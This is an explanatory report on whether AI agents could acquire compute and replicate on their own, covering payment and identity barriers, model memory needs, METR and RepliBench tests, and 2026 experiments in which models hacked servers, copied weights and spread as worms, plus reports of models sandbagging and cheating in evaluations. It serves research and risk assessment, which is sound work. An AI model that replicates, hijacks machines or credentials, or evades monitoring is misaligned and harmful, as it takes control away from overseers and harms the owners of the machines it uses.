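# How hard it is for an AI agent to acquire computing power on its own

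## What an AI agent needs to obtain computing power

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. Like any program, it needs machines to run on. A person or company normally provides the machines, pays the bills and can switch them off. Researchers and government institutes also study the case in which an agent obtains computing power ("compute") on its own and keeps running outside its operator's control. How hard that would be depends a good deal on the kind of model inside the agent and where the machines come from.

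A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that its developer set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Large models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many calculations at once. Cloud companies rent them out by the hour, often in servers that hold eight.

Developers offer models in two forms. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and customers use it over the internet through an account. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work this way, and customers never receive the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Some models come in both forms. For example, people can download the Chinese model Kimi K3 or pay to use it on its developer's machines, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

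Developers have much more control over closed models, whose weights stay private, than over models whose weights they have released. Closed models are easier to monitor and to protect against misuse, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers cannot take back weights they have released, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting spread of risk as irreversible.

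### Three routes to compute

An agent could pay for compute, use what its operator already has, or take it from others. Each route has been tested or seen in real incidents.

To pay for computing power, an agent needs money and a seller willing to deal with it. The essay *Personality self-replicators*, on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, describes experiments with agents that try to fund themselves through gig work, prediction markets or new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed, though the essay cautions that it is very hard to separate hype from reality here.

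An agent may not need to earn money if its operator has already opened the accounts it needs. People give agents passwords and card numbers to let them do useful work, or leave a browser logged in to a payment service. The same essay gives a harmless example in which a user tells her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it rents a server through her cloud account and starts the copy there. An agent could use her credentials in the same way without being told to.

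AI companies' own agents have the most compute within reach because they work close to large stocks of GPUs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* covers METR's May 2026 report on whether agents could start a rogue deployment inside an AI company.

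Stealing computing power means breaking into other people's machines or using stolen credentials to run work at the victim's expense. Human criminals have done this for years. AI models have also broken into outside systems during security tests that went wrong, and Anthropic has published an assessment of the incidents involving its own models.

### The barriers

Six barriers stand along these routes.

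1. Money. An agent that rents compute must have funds in a form that the seller accepts, and must keep finding more for as long as it keeps renting.
2. Identity checks. Sellers and banks have procedures for establishing who a customer is, also known as "know your customer" or KYC. An agent has no legal identity of its own to present.
3. Quotas and scarce chips. A quota is the limit that a cloud provider sets on how much an account may rent. A generous quota is still of little use when other customers have already booked the GPUs. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June.
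4. Access to guarded systems. Passwords, separated networks and monitoring protect the machines that an agent might take over. They also protect the weights of closed models, which an agent running on such a model would need before it could run the same model elsewhere.
5. Hardware large enough for the model. A machine may be easy to get and still be far too small.
6. Persistence. This means keeping access to a machine over time, despite faults, bills and people who try to remove the intruder.

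Which of these obstacles an agent faces depends on its route. An agent that pays has to deal with money, identity checks and quotas. An agent that breaks into other people's computers avoids payment and identity checks, but it must get past security measures, and the victim has strong reason to remove it. An agent that uses its operator's accounts has the easiest start, because a person has already passed the identity check and attached a means of payment, but the operator receives the bill and can close the account. On all three routes, an agent that is to run its own copy of a model also needs large enough hardware.

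### How much memory a model takes

To run a model at full speed, a machine must hold the weights in the memory of its GPUs. The space they take up is a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. They can cut the memory to a quarter by rounding each number to 4 bits, which is called quantization. This can make a model worse, but developers can train models to tolerate it. Google says the 4-bit versions of its open-weight Gemma 4 models perform almost identically to the originals, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights.

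At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters needs about 13 GB of memory (26 billion × 0.5 bytes). Google lists 14.4 GB for the Gemma 4 model of that size, which includes some overhead. One high-end gaming GPU can hold this. Small models can also run on an ordinary processor, but more slowly.

A model with 5 trillion parameters needs about 2.5 TB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the weights alone fill almost four such servers. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, but models of this size are plausible. Elon Musk told investors that his company's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Mistral Large 4 falls between the extremes, with 1 trillion parameters. The French company Mistral released its weights in October 2026, according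 to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Servers needed for the weights alone (eight 80 GB GPUs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 billion | 13 GB | One GPU is enough |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 3 |
| A 5-trillion-parameter model | 5 trillion | 2.5 TB | 4 |
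| Grok 5, as announced | 6 trillion | 3 TB | 5 |

Real installations need more than this because the model also uses working memory for the text it is handling, and the amount grows as the text gets longer. Agents need a lot of it because they build up long records of what they have done. A 5-trillion-parameter model on four servers would have only about 60 GB to spare across 32 GPUs, so it would probably need a fifth server.

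Several companies have published what it takes to run Kimi K3, which provides a good check on the arithmetic. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the downloaded weights at about 1,561 GB, somewhat above the 1.4 TB in the table, because not all of them use 4 bits. It ran the model on four servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each for $64 an hour, which is about $1,500 a day or $46,000 for a 30-day month. The weights would have fitted on three servers, and the rest of the memory went to overhead and working space. Newer chips have more memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used program for running models, Kimi K3 barely fits on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs and needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200 GPUs or 16 GB200s for a single copy.

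Like other recent models, Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its parameters, 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves a great deal of calculation but very little memory. The parameters in use change from token to token, so all of them must be in memory to keep the model fast, as Google explains for its own model of this type.

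The servers must also work as one machine, exchanging data for every token. vLLM lists network bandwidth among the things that can limit speed even in a data centre. Thirty-two GPUs spread across the homes and offices of 32 victims would therefore be a poor substitute for four linked servers. An intruder who wants to run a large model needs a victim that owns a GPU cluster.

### Agents that need only an account

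An agent built on a hosted model needs none of this hardware, because the provider's machines do the heavy calculation. The agent's own computer only has to run a modest program that sends text to the model, receives the reply and carries out the next step. According to OpenClaw's guide *Raspberry Pi*, OpenClaw, a popular free program for running agents, works on a Raspberry Pi, a basic computer that costs $35 to $80.

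Such an agent is also very easy to copy. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 KB, as *Personality self-replicators* points out, and the rest of the software is free to download. The essay compares this with about 1 TB for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at 16 bits. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files take a fraction of a second to upload. A terabyte would take more than nine days. (Over a data-centre line a thousand times faster, it would take about a quarter of an hour, so the home figure is the extreme case.)

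An agent that uses a provider's model needs only a small server of its own, but it depends on that provider. Every step the agent takes passes through the provider's machines, and if the provider closes the account, every copy of the agent that relies on it stops working. Providers can refuse service to many users at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order did not concern runaway agents, but it relied on the same power. The company that hosts the agent's server can also shut it down, and a bank can block the agent's card.

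These measures work only if somebody notices the agent. According to the essay, an agent that does no visible harm looks much like any other web application that calls a hosted model. An agent that loses one account may also be able to switch to another provider. Open-weight models make this easier because any company with the hardware can host them, so no single company can withdraw them from everyone.

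An agent with its own copy of the weights needs a lot of hardware, but the model's provider can't intervene. If the agent uses the model through an account instead, it needs hardly any hardware, but the provider can still intervene. The essay describes account-based agents as the lesser danger, more like computer viruses than like a model that has escaped with its weights, but predicts that they will cause trouble sooner because they need less skill.

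### Three separate questions

Whether an AI agent can "get compute" is three separate questions, though people often discuss it as one. Evidence that helps answer one of them may be of little use for the others.

Getting any compute at all is a low bar, since a small rented server, a free hosting plan or a hijacked office computer would count. A machine of this size is all an agent needs if it already has a working account with a model provider, but it may be useless to an agent that has to run the model from its own copy of the weights.

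Whether an agent can get enough computing power to run a model depends on how capable the model is. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a general index of ability to compare the best models that fit on different sizes of hardware. In September 2026, the best model for a single server was ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single GPU was 23 points below. The best open-weight models of any size do better. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months.

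Reaching any fixed level of ability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI added that the real lag could be somewhat longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, an agent running a model with last year's abilities would need far less hardware than one that had to match the newest models.

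An agent also needs to keep its compute and get more. A server that is shut off when the first bill goes unpaid is little more than a nuisance to its owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. To come close to that, an agent would have to survive attempts to remove it, and probably also replicate autonomously, which means setting up working copies of itself on further machines without human help. In tests during 2025, AISI found that models did better at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and compute, than at copying themselves onto machines and staying there.

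An agent might get around the barriers to obtaining a single server, but it would face them again as it expanded. A hundred installations of Kimi K3 like Hyperstack's would occupy 3,200 GPUs and cost $6,400 an hour, or about $56 million a year. An agent could perhaps pay for one installation with a stolen card or a lucky trade, but for a hundred it would need a steady income and thousands of GPUs from sellers or victims who did not notice or did not mind. METR nevertheless concluded in November 2024 that no decisive barrier would stop rogue agents from multiplying to a large scale, according to Longterm Wiki's summary.

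## Tests of the separate skills, from METR in 2023 to the UK's RepliBench

There are two ways to test whether an agent could replicate autonomously. A component test covers one skill, such as renting a server. The testers complete any earlier steps themselves, so the agent starts with a working account or the right file. In an end-to-end test, the agent must complete every step in one run and build on its own earlier work, including any mistakes. Component tests are easier to run safely and show which step holds an agent back, but an agent that does fairly well on every component can still fail at the full task.

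### METR's 2023 study

METR ran a pilot study with component tests in 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". By their definition, a system has this ability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

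- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more compute
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice that a plan is failing and try a different one.

The definition leaves out stealing the weights. The researchers reasoned that someone else might leak or steal them, so an agent could already have its weights when it starts.

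METR built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. "Scaffolding" programs connected the models to their tools. Three of the agents could browse the web and hand subtasks to new copies of themselves. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, for a total of 48 runs.

The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than real replication. An agent able to replicate under messy real conditions should have solved most or all of them, so widespread failure was good evidence that the agents could not replicate. Success on all 12 tasks would have been much weaker evidence that they could.

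The agents also received working accounts for most tasks, because they often failed to create their own. When a model refused a task, a human supervisor replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. One run needed ten such replacements, about 6% of the agent's actions. The study therefore tested ability and gave no indication of what the agents would choose to do.

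| Type of task | Number of tasks | Runs | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information in files or on the web | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Using an online service through an account provided | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Setting up a way to receive payments | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Setting up or retraining an open-weight model on a rented server | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Building an agent, or making sure one restarts | 2 | 8 | 0 |
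| Analysing an image | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Obtaining a password by deception (simulated, with a consenting volunteer) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 9 |

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs. Eight of the 12 tasks defeated all of them, and the best agent completed four.

The tasks on rented servers are the most relevant to acquiring compute. The agents already had a cloud account, so they did not need to get money or pass an identity check, but they still failed all eight runs. One received partial credit for renting a large server and downloading some of the code it needed. The others failed for mundane reasons. One did not save its login key, another wrongly concluded that it could not create one, and a third kept repeating commands that had already failed.

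In one run, an agent had to find web hosting by itself. It gave up on the first provider because of a security check, and at the second it got stuck in a loop, clicking the wrong part of the page.

The agents did no better at persistence. All four failed when the researchers asked them to make sure they would restart after an interruption. One issued a command that would have shut down its own program if the program had been running on that machine.

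Kinniment and colleagues found that the agents could often propose a plausible plan and carry out many of its steps, but could not recover when something went wrong. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it failed to complete. Agents also invented results, or blamed their credentials for mistakes in their code. Agents that handed a subtask to a copy of themselves often forgot to pass on the account details. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but could not work out how to access it.

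The researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate. They declined to say the same of the next generation, meaning models trained with about 100 times as much effective compute. Better scaffolding or further training might also make a large difference. They saw a hint of this in their own results, where the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it further only to be more helpful and less harmful. Each version attempted each task only once, so some of that gap could be luck.

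### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built a larger set of component tests called RepliBench. It has 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining compute and the money for it, replicating onto that compute, and persistence. The tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private to prevent misuse.

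The published trend is based on 11 of the 20 evaluations. According to AISI, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models, which AISI does not name, had success rates above 60%.

These scores can't be compared directly with METR's. METR's 2023 agents completed 19% of their runs, well above 5%, but METR had deliberately included some very easy tasks. These percentages depend on the choice of tasks as much as on the model, so the rise in scores on a fixed set of tasks is more informative than the scores themselves.

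Models with different abilities can also get the same average score. AISI normally has each model try each task ten times, calculates the success rate for each task and averages those rates. A model that always completed seven of 11 tasks and never completed the other four would score 64%. So would a model that completed every task about 64% of the time. The first model could never finish a chain that included one of the four tasks it always failed, while the second would sometimes finish such a chain.

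The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did better at obtaining money and compute than at replication and persistence.

An average over 11 tasks is also imprecise. Under AISI's method for error bars, the model with seven certain successes and four certain failures would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A rise from under 5% to over 60% is far too large to be noise of this kind, but a gap of a few points between two leading models would mean little.

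AISI's tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would have to do in reality, where it would need to complete several actions in a row while staying undetected. Even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or that it would try to, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025, AISI considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions and had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

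The need to stay undetected may be the most important of these differences. An agent in a test can fail nine times without consequences and succeed on the tenth try, but a cloud company may close an account after nine failed payments.

Other limitations could make the scores too low. AISI often lacks access to tools for training a model further, does not give models as much computing time as they could use, and does not always build scaffolding suited to the task. In summer 2026, AISI reported that raising an agent's compute limit in a test changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A well-funded developer or criminal might therefore get better performance from the same model than AISI did.

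In an independent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on whether they measure what they are meant to measure and whether their results carry over to real conditions. Only two dealt with autonomous replication. The reviewers counted the original RepliBench paper, from spring 2025, as weak evidence against the ability because models fell short on the separate tasks, and a self-copying experiment from the same year as weak evidence for it. They rated the evidence "speculative" because the two studies conflicted, and called the gap between component tasks and realistic replication "substantial".

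That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that it is also dated, since they looked for studies only up to August 2025 and assessed systems available up to the middle of that year. Their review did not include the scores above 60%. Even so, no component test can close the gap by itself, however high the score.

### From separate steps to a whole chain

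Suppose that an agent must complete five steps and that success at one has no bearing on success at the others. The chance of completing all five is the product of the separate chances:

chance of the whole chain = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of five steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Making each step 50% more reliable therefore makes the whole chain more than seven times as likely to succeed, so a steady rise in component scores could produce a rather sudden change in what agents can do from start to finish.

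Retries greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a step. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 60%, this is 84% with two attempts and about 94% with three.

| Success per attempt | Whole chain, one attempt per step | Up to two attempts per step | Up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 42% | 72% |
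| 75% | 24% | 72% | 92% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% | over 99% |

An agent could also start over. If each run has an 8% chance of success, nine independent runs give slightly better than even odds that at least one succeeds.

The table assumes that failure is free. Outside a test, a failed attempt can use up the agent's money or alert someone. Suppose that each failure carries a chance q of ending the whole run, for example because a provider closes the account, and that the agent otherwise tries again for as long as it takes. Its chance of getting through the step is then

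p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

With p = 60% and q = 50%, this gives the agent a 75% chance of completing each step and about a 24% chance of completing all five. If failure never ended the run, the agent would eventually complete every step. Sellers and security teams can therefore do a lot to stop an agent by noticing failed attempts and acting on them, even without making any step harder.

Failures can also be linked, which can raise or lower the result. When an agent fails repeatedly for the same reason, as in the loops in METR's study, retries help much less than they do in the table. In the extreme case, an agent completes a step on the first attempt in 60% of situations and never completes it in the rest. Its success rate on that step then stays at 60% however often it tries, and the rate for the whole chain stays at 8%.

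An agent's chance of completing all five steps can be higher if success at one step is linked to success at the others. If the same ability decides all five, an agent that manages one will tend to manage the rest. An agent that succeeds at each step in 60% of runs would complete the whole chain in 60% of runs if all its failures fell in the same runs. If they fell in different runs, it might never complete the chain, so the result could lie anywhere between zero and 60%. At 90% per step, the result must lie between 50% and 90%, because each step fails in only 10% of runs and five steps can therefore cause at most half of the runs to fail.

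All of this assumes that the success rate from a component test still applies when the step is part of a chain, which may not be true. Each step in a component test has a clean start, but in a chain the agent has to deal with the results of its earlier steps. For example, an agent that sets up a payment account and then loses access to it has nearly completed one step but made the next impossible. Component tests would miss many failures of this kind, which end-to-end tests would catch.

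An agent with uneven scores is less likely to complete the whole chain than one with the same average score at every step. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at each of three early steps and 30% of the time at each of two late ones. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that AISI found. The agent's average is 66%, but its chance of completing the chain is 6.6%, about half of what it would be with 66% at all five steps. Perfecting the early steps would raise that chance only to 9%, while doubling the success rate at the two late steps would raise it to 26%. With this pattern, better scores for replication and persistence would be a more serious warning than further gains in obtaining compute.

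### Results from 2026

AISI had published no newer RepliBench scores by late November 2026, so the latest public figures are more than a year old and cover models that are now several generations behind.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, focus on dangers other than replication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for AI self-improvement, but has no headline rating for replication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, is the first to rate one of the company's models "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This skill is relevant to gaining computing power by breaking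 into other people's machines, but it doesn't show whether the model could install itself on such a machine and keep running there.

Some evidence suggests that models have improved at long sequences of steps. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. The agents of 2023 usually failed well before that point. Replication is a different task, but it also requires an agent to build on its own earlier results.

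The tests have become harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform on an evaluation, could do so without being detected. A low score from such a model would be weaker evidence of inability than the failures of 2023 were. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests for signs that models had deliberately held back without being told to. It found none but cautioned that its monitors might have missed some. Scores may also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If models also cheat in replication tests, some of their successes will not carry over to real conditions.

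Experiments that require an agent to copy itself to another machine partly avoid this difficulty, since a working copy is hard to fake.

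## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines

By 2025, researchers had seen models copy themselves to a second machine, but only after giving the models access to it. In one such experiment, a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time. Two experiments in 2026 made the task harder. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, required its agents to break into the second machine first. Anthropic used hardware comparable to a cheap television box instead of servers.

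### Palisade's experiment on GPU servers

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,000 trials at Palisade. Each agent started on one machine with written instructions to break into another and install a working copy there. A complete copy consisted of a model's weights, the software to run them, and the agent program with its instructions. The researchers had deliberately built a security flaw into the second machine and given it the GPUs the model would need. In most trials, the two machines were separate compartments of one large server. A trial counted as a success only if the copied model answered requests on the second machine.

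The open-weight models in the test were all Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, a model with 122 billion parameters.

| Model doing the copying | Complete copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
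| Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's best-known result is a rise from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, but the gap is far too wide to be luck. The 95% error bars run from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

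In Palisade's experiments, Claude installed another developer's model, Qwen, in 81% of runs. The copy would have had Qwen's abilities, not Claude's, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. Palisade did not test whether a closed model could obtain its own weights.

Palisade's main figures exclude runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable in a test of ability, but it makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Anyone who released one of these models with orders to spread would have to deal with refusals, although Air and colleagues found that these were inconsistent and depended on how the instructions were worded.

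### Where the improvement came from

The researchers recorded how far each run got. The percentages below are shares of the runs without a refusal.

| Model | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model | Model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
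| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, so the rise to 81% came from the newer Claude models getting better at the work that follows a break-in, not at hacking. That work is closer to ordinary system administration, and AISI's component tests had also found models weakest at it.

Much of the gain came from one step, getting an answer from the copied model after starting it. Opus 4.5 did this in only six of the 26 runs in which it started the copy, and Opus 4.6 did it in 29 of 34. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at that step alone, its overall success rate would have been about 60% instead of 16%. Anthropic released the two models only three months apart.

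The open-weight models had more trouble breaking in, and Qwen3.5-122B also failed in many runs when it handed the copying over to a second agent. In half of the runs in which Qwen had full control of the target, the second agent never started. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the handover to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text. They did not try to tune the agent software to any of the models, so better software could raise the success rates without any change in the models.

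As these abilities grew, Anthropic and OpenAI gave them less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a model's release. This helps explain why recent system cards have no headline rating for replication.

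### From one copy to a chain

A model that copies itself is a much bigger problem if the copy can make further copies. Palisade tested this with Qwen3.6-27B and four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the model one instruction on the first server and did not intervene again. It broke into the second server and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third server, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different security flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

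A single successful chain proves only that one is possible. The trials with Qwen3.5-122B give a better idea of how often an agent would complete one. The original succeeded against its target in 19% of runs, a copy succeeded against the next target in 9%, and a copy of that copy succeeded against a third in 6%. With one attempt at each target, all three would succeed about once in 900 tries.

An agent outside a test could make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a copy needs 1/p attempts on average to produce another copy, which is about 5, 11 and 16 attempts at the three rates above. The number of copies grows only if they get more attempts than that before someone removes them. Refusals would raise the number of attempts needed. At the third stage, the copies refused in 327 of 421 runs, so one run in 70 succeeded.

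Even low success rates would produce rapid growth if there were always another target. Each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. If every copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6% of the time, and no copies refused or were removed, the number of copies would double about twice a day.

A third experiment, led by the University of Toronto, suggests how this can work in a network with many targets. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over and worked out a separate attack for each new one. The newsletter Import AI (2026) put the worm's success rate for a full attack at about 37%. According to the website Rogue AI Agent Tracker, the worm still reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in an isolated network over 15 experiments,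 with up to seven generations of copies.

Targets would be much harder to find outside a laboratory. Palisade gave its agents the address of each target, and every target had suitable GPUs and enough disk space for the weights (about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B). Only a small fraction of servers reachable over the internet have such GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

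The targets also lacked the defences a company would normally have, such as firewalls and software that looks for intruders. Qwen3.6-27B needs one data-centre GPU, which can be rented for $1 to $2 an hour. For an agent that could pass an identity check, renting one would be easier than getting past those defences.

### Anthropic's experiment on household devices

Household devices are numerous and their owners rarely watch them, but each one is very weak. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* how they tested whether a model could run on such hardware. They belong to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous uses of AI models.

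The researchers first tested whether off-brand Android TV boxes could run a useful model. They split the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 boxes, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box had 4 GB of memory and cost about $55, for a total of about $825. The model was too large for any single box, but it ran on the 15 together.

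*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a language model running at 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words, an hour. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens of plans and commands to set up one new copy, the writing alone would take three days at that speed. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators of this kind to double in number over a period of days.

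Smaller models avoid the delay but make more mistakes. Saxton, a blogger on AI security, put a model with 1 billion parameters on a small computer with 4 GB of memory that helps run his house. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as Anthropic's TV boxes. He gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control and told it to refuse requests for any others. When he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model produced a command to switch it on. A version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 GB of memory, more than the 3 GB the computer had to spare.

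The second part of Anthropic's work tested whether a worm could spread across a simulated network. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Among the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%.

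GLM-5.2 could spread to other machines, but it is much larger than the models that the warning is about, which have 30 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic needed 15 TV boxes for a model with 26 billion parameters, so eight real boxes would have been far too few to hold GLM-5.2. The models small enough for a handful of devices could not spread.

The small models did well at individual steps. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.1 8B among the models Anthropic used. These models made mistakes when they had to do the steps in sequence.

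Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This matters for estimates of how fast a worm would spread. In Palisade's trials, the success rate fell from one generation to the next, although the targets also changed, but it could rise in a worm that keeps notes.

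### The forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 and think replicators built on them may be possible soon after. They measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and extended the trend.

Palisade's results offer some support for this. Qwen3.5-35B never completed a copy in 25 runs, while its successor, Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters, did so in four of 31. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under Anthropic's limit of 30 billion parameters, succeeded in a third of its runs. So by May 2026 a small model had already carried out all the steps in a single run, on a server with a data-centre GPU. Installing a model on a TV box is probably harder because the box has so little memory. Qwen3.6-27B might also have done better in Anthropic's test than the small models named above.

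The forecast covers models of up to 30 billion parameters, which makes it less alarming than it may sound. The most capable of those would still need about 15 boxes working together and would write only 1,000 words an hour. A model that fits on one 4 GB box can have only a few billion parameters, and the trend would have to continue for longer before a model that small matched GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 also achieved its result in a simplified test, so a small model that matched it would be able to pass that same test. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that called the finding "necessarily tempered" by the difficulties the researchers ran into.

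### What critics said, and how far they are right

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". His reasons, which Nolan quotes, were that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and the target machines required no login.

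Palisade's experiment drew similar criticism. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and directed them at machines with many security flaws. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the experiment was closer to automated hacking than to "machine life".

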